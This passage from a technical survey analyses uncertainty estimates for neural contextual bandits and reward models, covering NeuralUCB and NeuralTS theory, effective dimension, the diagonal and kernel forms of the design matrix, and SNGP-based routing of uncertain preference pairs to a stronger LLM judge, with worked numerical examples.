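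Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability in a large enough network. They use the matrix $H$ of NTK values for all pairs of inputs, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, and assume that its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is positive. If $m$ is at least of order $T^4K^4L^6/\lambda_0^4$, up to a logarithmic factor, then a solution exists with

$$\sqrt m\,\|\theta^*-\theta_0\| \le \sqrt{2\,h^\top H^{-1}h},$$

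where $h$ is the vector of true rewards.

So on those inputs the reward is exactly linear in the gradient features. This is because there are more unknowns than equations, so even random rewards would have a perfect fit. The result doesn't extend to inputs outside the list. Even on the list, the network's linearisation predicts the right rewards at $\theta^*$, but the network itself may not.

When the reward changes sharply between inputs with similar gradients, $\theta^*-\theta_0$ must be longer, which requires a larger $S$ and therefore a larger radius. Suppose two inputs have scaled gradients of length 1 with inner product 0.99. $S$ must be at least 1.4 if both inputs have reward 1, but at least 10 if one has reward 1 and the other 0. The learner can't compute $S$ because it depends on the true rewards.

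The second lemma in the NeuralUCB paper shows that, with high probability, $\theta^*$ stays inside the confidence ellipsoid $\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|_Z \le \gamma/\sqrt m$ in every round, where $\theta_t$ are the trained weights. The proof starts from ridge regression on the frozen gradients, where the linear theory gives an ellipsoid around the ridge solution. It then shows that gradient descent ends close to that solution, and that the $Z$ built from changing gradients is close to the one built from frozen gradients. The correction terms in $\gamma$ cover both errors. The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the linear case then gives the term NeuralUCB adds to its prediction.

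### Effective dimension

With one feature per weight, the linear regret bound of $d\sqrt T$ would be useless, because a network usually has far more weights than the bandit has rounds.

The number of features enters the linear theory through $\log(\det Z/\det\lambda I)$, which controls both the radius and the sum of the squared widths. It equals the sum of $\log(1+s_i/\lambda)$, where the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of the summed outer products. After $t$ rounds, at most $t$ of these eigenvalues are positive, and the others each contribute $\log 1 = 0$. Extra weights therefore add nothing to the bound unless the gradients in the data vary along them.

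Zhou and colleagues express this with the effective dimension

$$\tilde d = \frac{\log\det(I + H/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)},$$

which roughly counts the directions in which the gradients vary substantially. Their regret bound grows as $\tilde d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. $H$ covers every action on offer, including those that the learner never takes.

The table below gives the value of their bound for three patterns of gradients, with each gradient scaled to length 1. It assumes $K=4$, $\lambda=1$, $\nu=0.5$, $\delta=0.05$ and that training converges fully. It also uses $S=1$, the smallest value the theorem allows here, so the bound is smaller than it would be for most reward functions. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed $T$.

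| Directions of the gradients | $\tilde d$ at $T=10^4$ | Regret bound at $T=10^4$ | Regret bound at $T=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the same | 1.0 | 4,400 | 55,000 |
| Spread evenly over ten | 7.8 | 18,700 | 270,000 |
| All perpendicular | 2,616 | 4.3 million | 4.2 billion |

With ten directions, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret at 10,000 rounds, so it is uninformative there, but it is useful at a million. With perpendicular gradients, the bound grows faster than $T$. In that case the learner can't learn anything about one input from the others, so no method based on this kernel could generalise.

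### Network size and tuning

The ellipsoid lemma requires $m$ to grow at least as fast as $T^7$. For 10,000 rounds, $T^7$ is $10^{28}$, before any constants. Zhou and colleagues used 20 hidden units on synthetic problems of that length and 100 on real datasets with 15,000 rounds. NeuralTS has a stricter condition, which grows as $T^{13}$, and Zhang, Li and colleagues also used 100 units. Both groups acknowledge the gap. Zhou and colleagues think their requirement is probably not tight, and Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the current state of NTK theory.

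The theory depends on the weights barely moving during training, and it bounds their movement by $2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$. For the synthetic problems with $\lambda = 1$, this bound is about 45 by the last round, while the initial weights have a norm of about 6.5. The actual movement may have been much smaller, but the theorem gives no reason to think the linearisation was accurate.

The experiments also replaced the formula for the radius with a tuned value. Zhou and colleagues held $\gamma$ constant, tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the synthetic problems, and reported the best result. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried values of $\nu$ from 0.00001 to 0.1. As with a tuned final-layer method, the widths are then meaningful only relative to one another.

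### The worst-case objection

Even an infinitely large network might not make the regret bound useful. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, argue that the bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS grow at least linearly with $T$ in the worst case. Up to constants, the NeuralUCB bound is

$$\sqrt T\,\big(D + S\sqrt{\lambda D}\big), \qquad D = \log\det(I+H/\lambda) = \sum_i\log(1+\lambda_i/\lambda),$$

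where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. The argument is that no choice of eigenvalues can keep both terms small. Eigenvalues that are large compared with $\lambda$ increase $D$. Small ones increase $S$, because

$$S^2 \ge h^\top H^{-1}h = \sum_i \frac{(u_i^\top h)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the eigenvector for $\lambda_i$. If $u_i^\top h$ is at least some constant $\xi$ between 0 and 1 for every eigenvector, then each of the $TK$ eigenvalues adds to one term or the other, and the bound is at least $\xi\sqrt K\,T$.

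A second argument does not depend on a special reward vector. If the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above a fixed constant as $T$ grows, then $D$ grows at least in proportion to $TK$, and the NeuralTS bound grows at least as fast as $T^{1.5}$. The last row of the table shows this case.

The first argument contains a slip. Deb and colleagues pick a reward vector at an angle of 45 degrees to every eigenvector. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, so the squared cosines of these angles must add up to 1, which is possible only if there are two eigenvectors. The proof actually needs every inner product $u_i^\top h$ to be above a constant, which is the condition given in the remark after the theorem. That requires a vector whose length grows as $\sqrt{TK}$, which rewards between 0 and 1 allow.

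A more important limitation is that these theorems show only that the published upper bound on regret grows at least linearly. Deb and colleagues head the relevant sections "$\Omega(T)$ regret", which would mean that the regret itself grows at least linearly, but NeuralUCB's actual regret could still be far below the bound.

Both papers also partly answer the objection. Zhou and colleagues note that $\tilde d$ is at most the dimension of the kernel's feature space (when its features have length at most 1), and that it grows only logarithmically with $T$ in several special cases. Deb and colleagues accept that the bound returns to roughly $\sqrt T$ when the eigenvalues fall off fast enough.

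The claim that polynomial eigenvalue decay is enough looks too generous. If the $i$-th eigenvalue is about $TK\,i^{-\beta}$, then about $(TK/\lambda)^{1/\beta}$ eigenvalues exceed $\lambda$, and $\tilde d$ grows roughly as $T^{1/\beta}$. The bound $\tilde d\sqrt T$ therefore grows more slowly than $T$ only if $\beta > 2$. If each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction of the one before, $\tilde d$ grows logarithmically. How strong the objection is thus depends on the data, and one can check this by computing the eigenvalues of the matrix of gradient inner products on a sample of inputs.

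Deb and colleagues propose algorithms whose regret bounds don't involve $\tilde d$. One of them, NeuSquareCB, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors. It chooses actions at random, with lower probability for those that look worse than the current best. This avoids inverting a matrix but produces no error bar, so it can't replace the width for penalising uncertain responses.

### The kernel form

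$Z$ has a row and a column for every weight, but an equivalent formula needs only a row and a column for every observation. Put the $n$ scaled training gradients $g(x_i)/\sqrt m$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $J$, so that $Z = \lambda I + JJ^\top$. The matrix $J^\top J$ is only $n\times n$, and its entries are the NTK values $k(x_i,x_j) = g(x_i)^\top g(x_j)/m$. The standard matrix inversion lemma then gives

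$$\frac{g(x)^\top Z^{-1}g(x)}{m} = \frac1\lambda\Big(k(x,x) - k_x^\top\big(J^\top J+\lambda I\big)^{-1}k_x\Big),$$

where $k_x$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each training input. The first term is the squared width with no data, up to the factor $1/\lambda$. The second is the reduction due to training inputs with similar gradients.

The two forms give exactly the same width and differ only in computation. Zhou and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a network of about 784,000 weights. The full $Z$ for that network has $6\times10^{11}$ entries and takes up about 2.5 TB in 32-bit numbers. After 15,000 rounds, the kernel matrix would take up 0.9 GB, and the training gradients needed to compute $k_x$ would take up about 47 GB if stored in full.

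But the kernel matrix grows with the data. For a reward model trained on 170,000 comparisons, it has $2.9\times10^{10}$ entries and takes up about 116 GB, which is still far smaller than the full $Z$ of a 7-billion-parameter model. Computing the width for a new response also requires a kernel value between that response and every training comparison.

### What the diagonal approximation discards

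On their real datasets, Zhou and colleagues computed the full-gradient width from only the diagonal of $Z$ instead of using the kernel form. This makes inversion trivial, because each weight has its own diagonal entry to divide by. Zhang, Li and colleagues did the same, and Deb and colleagues used the diagonal when they ran both algorithms as baselines. Published results for NeuralUCB on real data therefore often use a different width from the one in the theory.

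An example with two weights shows how different it can be. Suppose the data contain 100 inputs, all with the scaled gradient $(1,1)$, and $\lambda=1$. Then

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}101 & 100\\ 100 & 101\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 201 along $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. Both vectors have squared length 2, so their squared widths are $2/201$ and $2$. The diagonal approximation replaces the off-diagonal 100s with zeros, which gives both vectors a squared width of $2/101$.

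| Gradient of the new input | Squared width, full $Z$ | Squared width, diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, seen 100 times | 0.00995 | 0.0198 |
| $(1,-1)$, never seen | 2 | 0.0198 |

The kernel form gives the same exact values. For $(1,1)$, each of the 100 kernel values is 2, so the squared width is $2 - 400/201 = 0.00995$. For $(1,-1)$, the kernel values are all zero, so the squared width stays at 2.

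The true width of the unseen input is 14 times that of the familiar one, but using the diagonal alone makes them equal. The data show how the reward responds when both weights change together, but not when they change in opposite directions. The off-diagonal entries contain this information, while the diagonal shows only that the data involved each weight 100 times.

Tuning $\gamma$ can't fix this, because a larger $\gamma$ would scale both error bars by the same factor and they still wouldn't rank the two inputs. The approximate width for the unseen input is about ten times too small.

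With more weights, the diagonal approximation can also greatly overstate the uncertainty of familiar inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 weights and 100 training gradients whose entries are all 1. An input with the same gradient has a true width of 0.10, but the diagonal approximation gives 9.95. It also gives 9.95 for an input whose gradient entries alternate between 1 and −1, although the true width is 100. Real gradients are less extreme, and the approximation is exact when the off-diagonal entries of $Z$ are zero.

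In the bandit datasets, $Z$ is somewhat closer to diagonal than it would be for most data. Zhou and colleagues gave each action its own block of the input vector and filled the other blocks with zeros. Two first-layer weights connected to different actions' blocks never both have nonzero gradients, so the corresponding off-diagonal entries of $Z$ are zero. The diagonal can therefore still be used to distinguish a rarely tried action from a common one. A language-model reward model has no such blocks, because all responses pass through the same weights.

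The approximation may not have been necessary on some of the datasets. The network for Statlog had about 5,700 weights, so the full $Z$ would have taken about 130 MB. For larger models, random projection is an alternative that shortens the gradients and roughly preserves their inner products.

### Gradient differences for comparisons

With comparison data, $Z$ needs gradient differences, just as $A_{\text{diff}}$ needs differences of final-layer features. Verma and colleagues (2025) use this approach in their work on neural dueling bandits. A dueling bandit is a bandit in which the learner picks two actions and observes only which one wins. For comparisons between $x_i$ and $x_i'$, the design matrix is

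$$Z_{\text{diff}} = \lambda I + \frac1m\sum_i \big(g(x_i)-g(x_i')\big)\big(g(x_i)-g(x_i')\big)^\top ,$$

and the width of the difference between two new responses $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\sqrt{\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)^\top Z_{\text{diff}}^{-1}\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)/m}.$$

Training uses the Bradley–Terry probability of each choice in place of the squared error. If the output has a bias term, the gradient with respect to the bias is 1 for every input, so it cancels in the difference, just as the overall level of the rewards does.

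For example, in the two-unit network from the first section, the gradients of the inputs $(1,2)$ and $(0,3)$ differ by $(0,0,0.5,-0.5,0,0)$. That network's output has no factor of $\sqrt m$, so we do not divide by $m$. After 100 comparisons of these two inputs with $\lambda=1$, the width of their difference is 0.10, while the width of the first input alone is still 3.2. As with the final layer, a cautious learner should therefore use the width relative to a reference response.

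To explore, a learner can choose the response with the highest estimate as the first of the pair. For the second, it can choose the candidate with the highest sum of estimate and bonus, where the bonus is the radius times the width of the candidate's difference from the first response. The bonus is large only if the data leave that difference uncertain.

The kernel form carries over as well. The kernel value between two comparisons is

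$$k(x_i,x_j) - k(x_i,x_j') - k(x_i',x_j) + k(x_i',x_j'),$$

so code that already computes NTK values between single responses needs only this extra step. The matrix has one row per comparison instead of one per response. Summing the outer products of each response's gradient separately would repeat the error of $A_{\text{sum}}$.

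## Working out what the final-layer width leaves out

The final-layer width and the full-gradient width use the same formula, so one can calculate exactly how much they differ. Split the gradient into the last-layer features $\phi(x)$ and the gradient $\psi(x)$ with respect to the hidden-layer weights:

$$g = \begin{pmatrix}\phi\\ \psi\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} A & B\\ B^\top & C\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \sum_i \phi_i\psi_i^\top, \quad C = \lambda I + \sum_i \psi_i\psi_i^\top .$$

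The top-left block of $Z$ is the final-layer design matrix $A$, as long as both widths use the same network weights, $\lambda$ and feature scaling.

### Why the full-gradient width is never smaller

For any vector $\theta$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(\theta^\top g)^2 \le (\theta^\top Z\theta)(g^\top Z^{-1}g)$, and the two sides are equal at $\theta = Z^{-1}g$. Therefore

$$g^\top Z^{-1}g = \max_{\theta\neq 0} \frac{(\theta^\top g)^2}{\theta^\top Z\,\theta}, \qquad \theta^\top Z\,\theta = \lambda\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_i(\theta^\top g_i)^2 .$$

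The vector $\theta$ can be read as a small change to the weights. The numerator is the squared change in the prediction for the new input. The denominator is $\lambda$ times the squared length of $\theta$, plus the squared changes in the predictions for the training inputs. The width is large if some change to the weights changes the new prediction a lot but the training predictions only a little.

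Now allow only changes to the last layer, $\theta = (a, 0)$. The ratio becomes $(a^\top\phi)^2/(a^\top A\,a)$, and its maximum is $\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi$, the squared final-layer width. A maximum over fewer candidates can't be larger, so

$$\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi \;\le\; g^\top Z^{-1}g .$$

Inverting $Z$ block by block gives the size of the gap:

$$g^\top Z^{-1}g = \phi^\top A^{-1}\phi + e^\top S^{-1}e, \qquad e = \psi - B^\top A^{-1}\phi, \quad S = C - B^\top A^{-1}B .$$

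The vector $B^\top A^{-1}\phi$ is a ridge prediction of $\psi(x)$ from $\phi(x)$, fitted on the training inputs, so $e$ is the part of the hidden-layer gradient that the last-layer features do not predict. The two widths are equal when $e$ is zero. They differ most when an input has last-layer features similar to those of the training inputs but a very different hidden-layer gradient.

The same proof works for comparisons if differences between two responses replace the single vectors in both matrices. It fails if the two widths use different scaling. NeuralUCB divides the outer products by the network width $m$, but Neural-LinUCB does not. If both formulas are applied to one network with $m = 2{,}000$ and the same $\lambda$, the last-layer features contribute 45 times less to the full-gradient width in any direction without data, and the final-layer width can be larger.

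The diagonal approximation can also make the full-gradient width smaller than the final-layer width. In the earlier example with 100 gradients of $(1,1)$, suppose both weights belong to the last layer. The exact final-layer width of $(1,-1)$ is 1.41, while the diagonal of $Z$ gives 0.14 plus the hidden layers' contribution. Practitioners also usually tune the multiplier separately for each method, so a larger width doesn't necessarily mean a larger error bar.

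### A network with one ReLU unit

The example network has one hidden unit, $f(x) = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x)$, with input weights $u = (1,0)$ and output weight $w = 1$. The training data are 100 copies of the input $(1,0)$, each with reward 1. The new input is $(1,3)$, and $\lambda = 1$.

| Input | $\phi$ | $g$ | Final-layer width | Full-gradient width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, seen 100 times | 1 | $(1,1,0)$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
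| $(1,3)$, never seen | 1 | $(1,1,3)$ | 0.10 | 3.0 |

The final-layer feature is 1 for both inputs, because the unit multiplies the second coordinate by zero. With $A = 101$, the final-layer width is $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$ for both. In the full-gradient calculation, the first two entries of $g$ contribute $2/201$ to the squared width. The third entry is zero in all the training gradients, so it contributes $3^2/\lambda = 9$ for the new input, and the full-gradient width is $\sqrt{9.01} \approx 3.0$.

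This large width comes from changing the second input weight. A network with input weights $(1,c)$ outputs 1 on every training input, whatever $c$ is, but it outputs $1+3c$ on $(1,3)$ as long as the unit stays active. The values $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ therefore fit the data equally well, but they predict rewards of 1 and 4 on $(1,3)$.

Suppose the true reward is $x_1 + x_2$. The network is then wrong by 3 on the new input. With the noise level and other settings from the ridge regression example, the radius is about 2.6 for the final layer and 2.7 for the full gradient. The error bars are therefore 0.26 and about 8, and only the full-gradient one is wide enough to include the true reward.

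If the true reward is just $x_1$, the prediction of 1 is exactly right and the error bar of 8 is unnecessary. A cautious learner would reject a good response because its lower bound is about −7, while a learner that explores would try it. One trial cuts the width from 3.0 to 0.95, but reducing it to 0.10 takes about 100. A real network may have thousands of such irrelevant directions.

We can't tell from the training data which case applies, because the second coordinate never varied. Using the final-layer width means assuming that the network was right to ignore that coordinate. For a reward model, this assumption has some support. The hidden layers come from a language model that learned from far more text than the preference data contain, so a feature it discards may well be irrelevant. But the language model was trained to predict text, and some differences that matter to annotators may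 be of little use for that.

There are also intermediate choices. Nothing forces the penalty $\lambda$ to be the same for all weights. With $\lambda = 1$ for the output weight and 100 for the input weights, the full-gradient width of $(1,3)$ falls from 3.0 to 0.32. As the penalty on the hidden weights goes to infinity, the full-gradient width becomes the final-layer width. (As before, training has to use the same penalties.)

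A change of scale inside the network has the same effect. If we multiply the input weights by 10 and divide the output weight by 10, the function is unchanged and the final-layer width stays at 0.10, but with $\lambda = 1$ everywhere the full-gradient width is again 0.32. So the size of the gap depends partly on how a network distributes scale between its layers, and a gap measured on one network is a poor guide to the gap on another.

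### The hidden-layer term in Neural-LinUCB

The theory of Neural-LinUCB contains this missing uncertainty explicitly, in the lemma that AdvPO's proof borrows. Xu and colleagues write the reward as $\theta^{*\top}\phi(x) + \zeta(x)$, where

$$\zeta(x) = \theta_0^\top\,\nabla_W\phi(x;W_0)\,(W^*-W_0)$$

is the effect of moving the hidden weights from $W_0$ to $W^*$. Their proof picks output weights $\theta^*$, subtracts $\theta^{*\top}\phi(x)$ from the reward of every input, and solves for hidden weights that make up the remainder. As in NeuralUCB's proof, a large enough network always has a solution. It exists for any choice of $\theta^*$, so the "true" last-layer weights are not unique: the part of the reward that $\theta^*$ doesn't explain simply goes into $\zeta$.

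In the one-unit example, if we take the initial weights to be the current ones, a true reward of $x_1 + x_2$ gives $\zeta(x) = x_2$, which is 0 on the training inputs and 3 on the new input.

Putting $\zeta$ into the ridge solution adds a third part to the error in the weights:

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = A^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i\varepsilon_i \;-\; \lambda A^{-1}\theta^* \;+\; A^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i\,\zeta(x_i) .$$

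The usual confidence radius covers the errors from the noise and the penalty. Xu and colleagues subtract the third part of the error, which they describe as a bias due to the learned representation, before applying the radius. The prediction for a new input also leaves out $\zeta(x)$. More data shrinks the error bar but need not shrink the bias or the error from leaving out $\zeta(x)$.

The bias can mislead a learner even when $\zeta$ is the same for all the training inputs. Suppose all 100 inputs are $(1,1)$ and the reward is $x_1+x_2 = 2$. The feature is 1 for each input, so ridge regression sets the output weight to 1.98, which includes the effect of the second coordinate. For the input $(1,0)$, the model then predicts 1.98 with a final-layer error bar of only 0.26, but the true reward is 1.

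The regret theorem deals with $\zeta$ by making the network extremely wide. Without constants, logarithms and factors for depth and feature count, the bound is

$$R_T \;\lesssim\; \alpha_T\sqrt{T} + \frac{\ell\,T\,\mathcal E}{m^{1/6}} .$$

The first term is the ordinary linear-bandit regret. In the second term, $\mathcal E$ measures how badly the network fits the true rewards, and $\ell$ limits how fast the gradient of $\phi$ at the initial weights can change between inputs. If $\ell$ and $\mathcal E$ are constants and $m$ is at least $T^3$, the second term also grows only as $\sqrt T$.

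For 15,000 rounds, $T^3$ hidden units would be $3.4\times10^{12}$. The networks in the experiments had 2,000, which makes $T/m^{1/6}$ about 4,200 before any constants. $\mathcal E$ also need not be small. If the network were off by 0.1 on each of the $15{,}000\times7$ inputs, and these errors lay in directions where the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix $H$ are about 1, $\mathcal E$ would be about 32 and the bound would exceed the largest possible regret.

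There is also a problem with treating $\ell$ as a constant. The proof compares the chosen action with the best one, so it needs only the difference between their values of $\zeta$. It bounds this difference by a multiple of $\ell\,\|x-x'\|\,\|W^*-W_0\|$, and the last factor shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. But the theorem also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of $H$ is positive. For any two inputs this implies

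$$\frac1m\,\big\|\theta_0^\top\big(\nabla_W\phi(x_i;W_0)-\nabla_W\phi(x_j;W_0)\big)\big\|^2 \;\approx\; H_{ii}+H_{jj}-2H_{ij} \;\ge\; 2\lambda_0 .$$

So $\ell$ must grow as $\sqrt m$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt m$, as in AdvPO's theorem. The bound is then at least proportional to $T$ at any width. Neural-LinUCB's actual regret may still be low, but the theorem doesn't show that widening a network removes the hidden-layer error. For an ordinary network, whether $\zeta$ matters depends on the data and the quality of the learned features.

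### Training the last layer or all layers at infinite width

For infinitely wide networks one can compare the two kinds of uncertainty without choosing particular weights. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, work with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel specifies the covariances. After observing data with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining variance at $x$ is

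$$k(x,x) - k_x^\top(K_{\text{data}}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x ,$$

where $K_{\text{data}}$ contains the kernel values between the training inputs. This is the kernel form of the squared width multiplied by $\lambda$, with $\lambda = \sigma^2$.

If training changes only the last layer of a randomly initialised network, the right kernel is the inner product of the last-layer features, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The NTK equals this kernel plus a contribution from the hidden layers, just as $g^\top g' = \phi^\top\phi' + \psi^\top\psi'$ in a finite network.

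Training all the layers isn't quite enough to get the NTK's variance, because the random function a network computes before training has only the NNGP variance. He et al. supply the missing hidden-layer variance by adding a fixed random function to each network's output. Independently trained networks are then samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel.

They prove the infinite-width version of the inequality, in which the NTK posterior variance is at least as large as that of an ordinary deep ensemble (several networks trained separately from different random weights), which is at least as large as the NNGP variance. The same ordering holds for the variance of the difference between two predictions, which is what matters for comparisons.

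Lisicki, Afkanpour and Taylor (2021), in *Empirical Analysis of Representation Learning and Exploration in Neural Kernel Bandits*, test both kernels in bandits and note that with ReLU units both are variants of the arc-cosine kernel, which has a simple formula. For a network with one hidden layer, no bias terms and inputs of length 1 at an angle $\omega$,

$$k_{\text{NNGP}} = \frac{\sin\omega+(\pi-\omega)\cos\omega}{\pi}, \qquad k_{\text{NTK}} = k_{\text{NNGP}} + \frac{(\pi-\omega)\cos\omega}{\pi} .$$

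At $\omega = 0$ these equal 1 and 2, the prior variances. Suppose the only training input is noise-free and 30 degrees from the new one. The NNGP kernel value is then 0.881, which leaves $1-0.881^2$, or 22%, of the prior variance. The NTK value is 1.603, which leaves $1-(1.603/2)^2$, or 36%.

| Angle to the training input | Variance left, last layer only (NNGP) | Variance left, all layers (NTK) |
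|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 10° | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| 30° | 22% | 36% |
| 60° | 63% | 78% |
| 90° | 90% | 97% |

At 30 degrees, the NTK variance is 3.2 times the NNGP variance, partly because its prior variance is twice as large. The ratio between the fractions of prior variance that remain under the two kernels is greatest close to the training data. For small angles, this fraction is about $\omega^2$ with the NNGP kernel but about $\omega/\pi$ with the NTK, because a small rotation of the input switches some ReLU units on or off and their gradients jump.

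These figures are for random features, whereas a neural-linear method trains its features first. The figures therefore illustrate the size of the hidden-layer part but don't predict the gap for a trained reward model. He and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the network's kernel stays fixed during training.

Their experiments give some idea of when the extra variance helps. On a curve-fitting problem with 20 training points in two clusters, the NNGP posterior was overconfident away from the clusters. They also trained ensembles on the first 700,000 flights in a set of date-ordered delay records and tested them on later flights. Ensembles with the added variance did slightly worse than ordinary ones on flights soon after the training period, but their advantage grew when the test data had shifted more.

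For digit classifiers tested on a mixture of digits and unrelated images, the added variance cut the error among predictions with at least 60% confidence by more than 15%, but raised the error on digits alone by about 0.2%. On a harder pair of image datasets, it made no clear difference to the error at a given confidence. The baselines were full ensembles rather than last-layer methods, so these results are evidence about hidden-layer variance in general. They fit the one-unit example, in which the extra uncertainty hurts slightly on familiar inputs and helps on some unfamiliar ones.

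### Errors that both widths miss

The full-gradient width accounts only for small changes around the current weights. In the one-unit network, the input $(-1,5)$ switches the unit off. Both $\phi$ and $g$ are then zero, and so are both widths, although no training input resembles this one. Yet input weights of $(1,1)$ fit the training data perfectly and give $(-1,5)$ a reward of 4. Small weight changes leave the predicted reward at zero because the unit stays off until the second input weight exceeds 0.2. A larger network usually has some active units for every input, so exact zeros are unlikely, but the widths still don't cover representations far from the trained one.

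Training several networks from different random weights can help with this. In the example, the training inputs never affect the second input weight, so without weight decay each network keeps its own random value and the networks disagree about $(-1,5)$. But networks trained this way don't always disagree. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that an ensemble will make confident mistakes away from the data if its members all make the same ones.

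Neither width reflects systematic label errors either. The design matrices contain no rewards, and the radius is derived for noise that averages to zero. Suppose annotators score a certain kind of response 0.5 too high because it sounds authoritative. After 10,000 such labels, the width for that kind of response is 0.01 and the error bar is about 0.03, but the estimate is wrong by 0.5. Collecting more labels of the same kind shrinks the error bar around the wrong value. A policy trained with a penalty on the width would receive almost no penalty for producing these responses.

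### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$ differ but have the same last-layer features, which is an example of feature collapse. The full-gradient width can separate them if their features still differ at an earlier layer and the gradient at that layer isn't zero.

An alternative is to train the network so that its features don't collapse. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty increases with the distance between an input and the training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced their method, Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), which makes two changes to a network.

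One option is to replace the linear output layer with a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the distance between two feature vectors. SNGP approximates this process with random cosine functions of the features, so in practice it is still a linear model with a design matrix. With the kernel $\exp(-(\phi-\phi')^2/2)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the one-unit network gives $(-1,5)$ a variance of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for the training input, so the width at $(-1,5)$ is no longer zero as it was in the previous example. But $(1,3)$ still gets 0.01, because it has the same feature as the training input.

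The other change, spectral normalisation, is meant to fix that. It limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add something to their input: $x \mapsto x + q(x)$. If two inputs are a distance $D$ apart and $q$ changes by at most $\alpha D$ between them, with $\alpha < 1$, then by the triangle inequality the outputs are at least $(1-\alpha)D$ apart. After $n$ blocks the distance lies between

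$$(1-\alpha)^n D \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\alpha)^n D .$$

With one block and $\alpha = 0.5$, the features of $(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$ would be at least 1.5 apart, and the variance at $(1,3)$ would be at least 0.90. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For 32 blocks, the lower factor is 0.034 when $\alpha = 0.1$ and about $2\times10^{-10}$ when $\alpha = 0.5$.

Liu and colleagues tested each change alone on a two-dimensional problem with two crescent-shaped classes. With only the Gaussian process layer, the network still made confident predictions at some points far from the data because its features had collapsed. With only spectral normalisation, the features were better, but the linear output layer still produced confident predictions far from the data. Predictions were less confident far from the training data only when they used both changes.

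They also accept that strict distance preservation is impossible when features have fewer dimensions than inputs, and probably undesirable, because a very tight limit pushes the network towards copying its input. This is the one-unit dilemma again, since features that keep the second coordinate give $(1,3)$ a large width whether or not that coordinate affects the reward. With SNGP, the network's training determines which differences count, rather than the width, and a developer can't apply it to a finished reward model without more training.

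Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a preference model this way. It starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, takes a prompt and two responses together, and outputs the difference in reward. They argue that uncertainty about a single response's reward is ill-defined, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward. The difference-based widths from the earlier sections also avoid this problem, and they need only one pass per response. Four responses therefore take four passes, while a model that reads pairs needs 12 to cover every pair in both orders.

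On three test sets, the SNGP model was only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points less accurate than an otherwise similar model with a linear output layer. Xu, Lu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger and slower judge, and compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Test set | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
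|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. The uncertainty helps predict which comparisons the model gets wrong. The benefit was smaller in policy training. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 29.8% with uncertainty-based routing and 28.5% with random routing.

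It is much less clear that distance preservation produced these gains. Random routing is a weak baseline, and an ordinary final-layer width might have beaten it too. The mathematical guarantee also doesn't apply to this model. Xu, Lu and colleagues normalise only the linear output layer in each transformer block, which doesn't ensure $\alpha < 1$ for the whole block. The guarantee also concerns all the token vectors together, whereas the preference model uses only the last one. Two responses can differ greatly at earlier tokens and still have nearly the same last vector, so feature collapse remains possible.

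## Reading the comparisons on dataset bandits

The full-gradient width covers uncertainty that the final-layer width leaves out, but it does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Most published evidence on whether it does comes from bandits that researchers build from ordinary labelled datasets.

Each example in a classification dataset has a list of attributes and a class. In every round the learner sees the attributes of one example and picks a class as its action. The reward is 1 if the class is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct guess therefore reveals the example's class, but with seven classes a wrong guess rules out only one of them. The experimenter knows every example's class and can compute an algorithm's regret, which is its number of mistakes.

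Regret in these bandits also includes mistakes that no learner could avoid. The best action is always the true label, even when the attributes don't determine it. In the Adult dataset, for example, the learner has to guess a person's occupation from census data. Random guesses among the 14 occupations are wrong 93% of the time. The best of the 53 algorithm versions that Riquelme and colleagues tested was still wrong about 69% of the time, and most of those mistakes probably have little to do with exploration.

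### Why many datasets need little exploration

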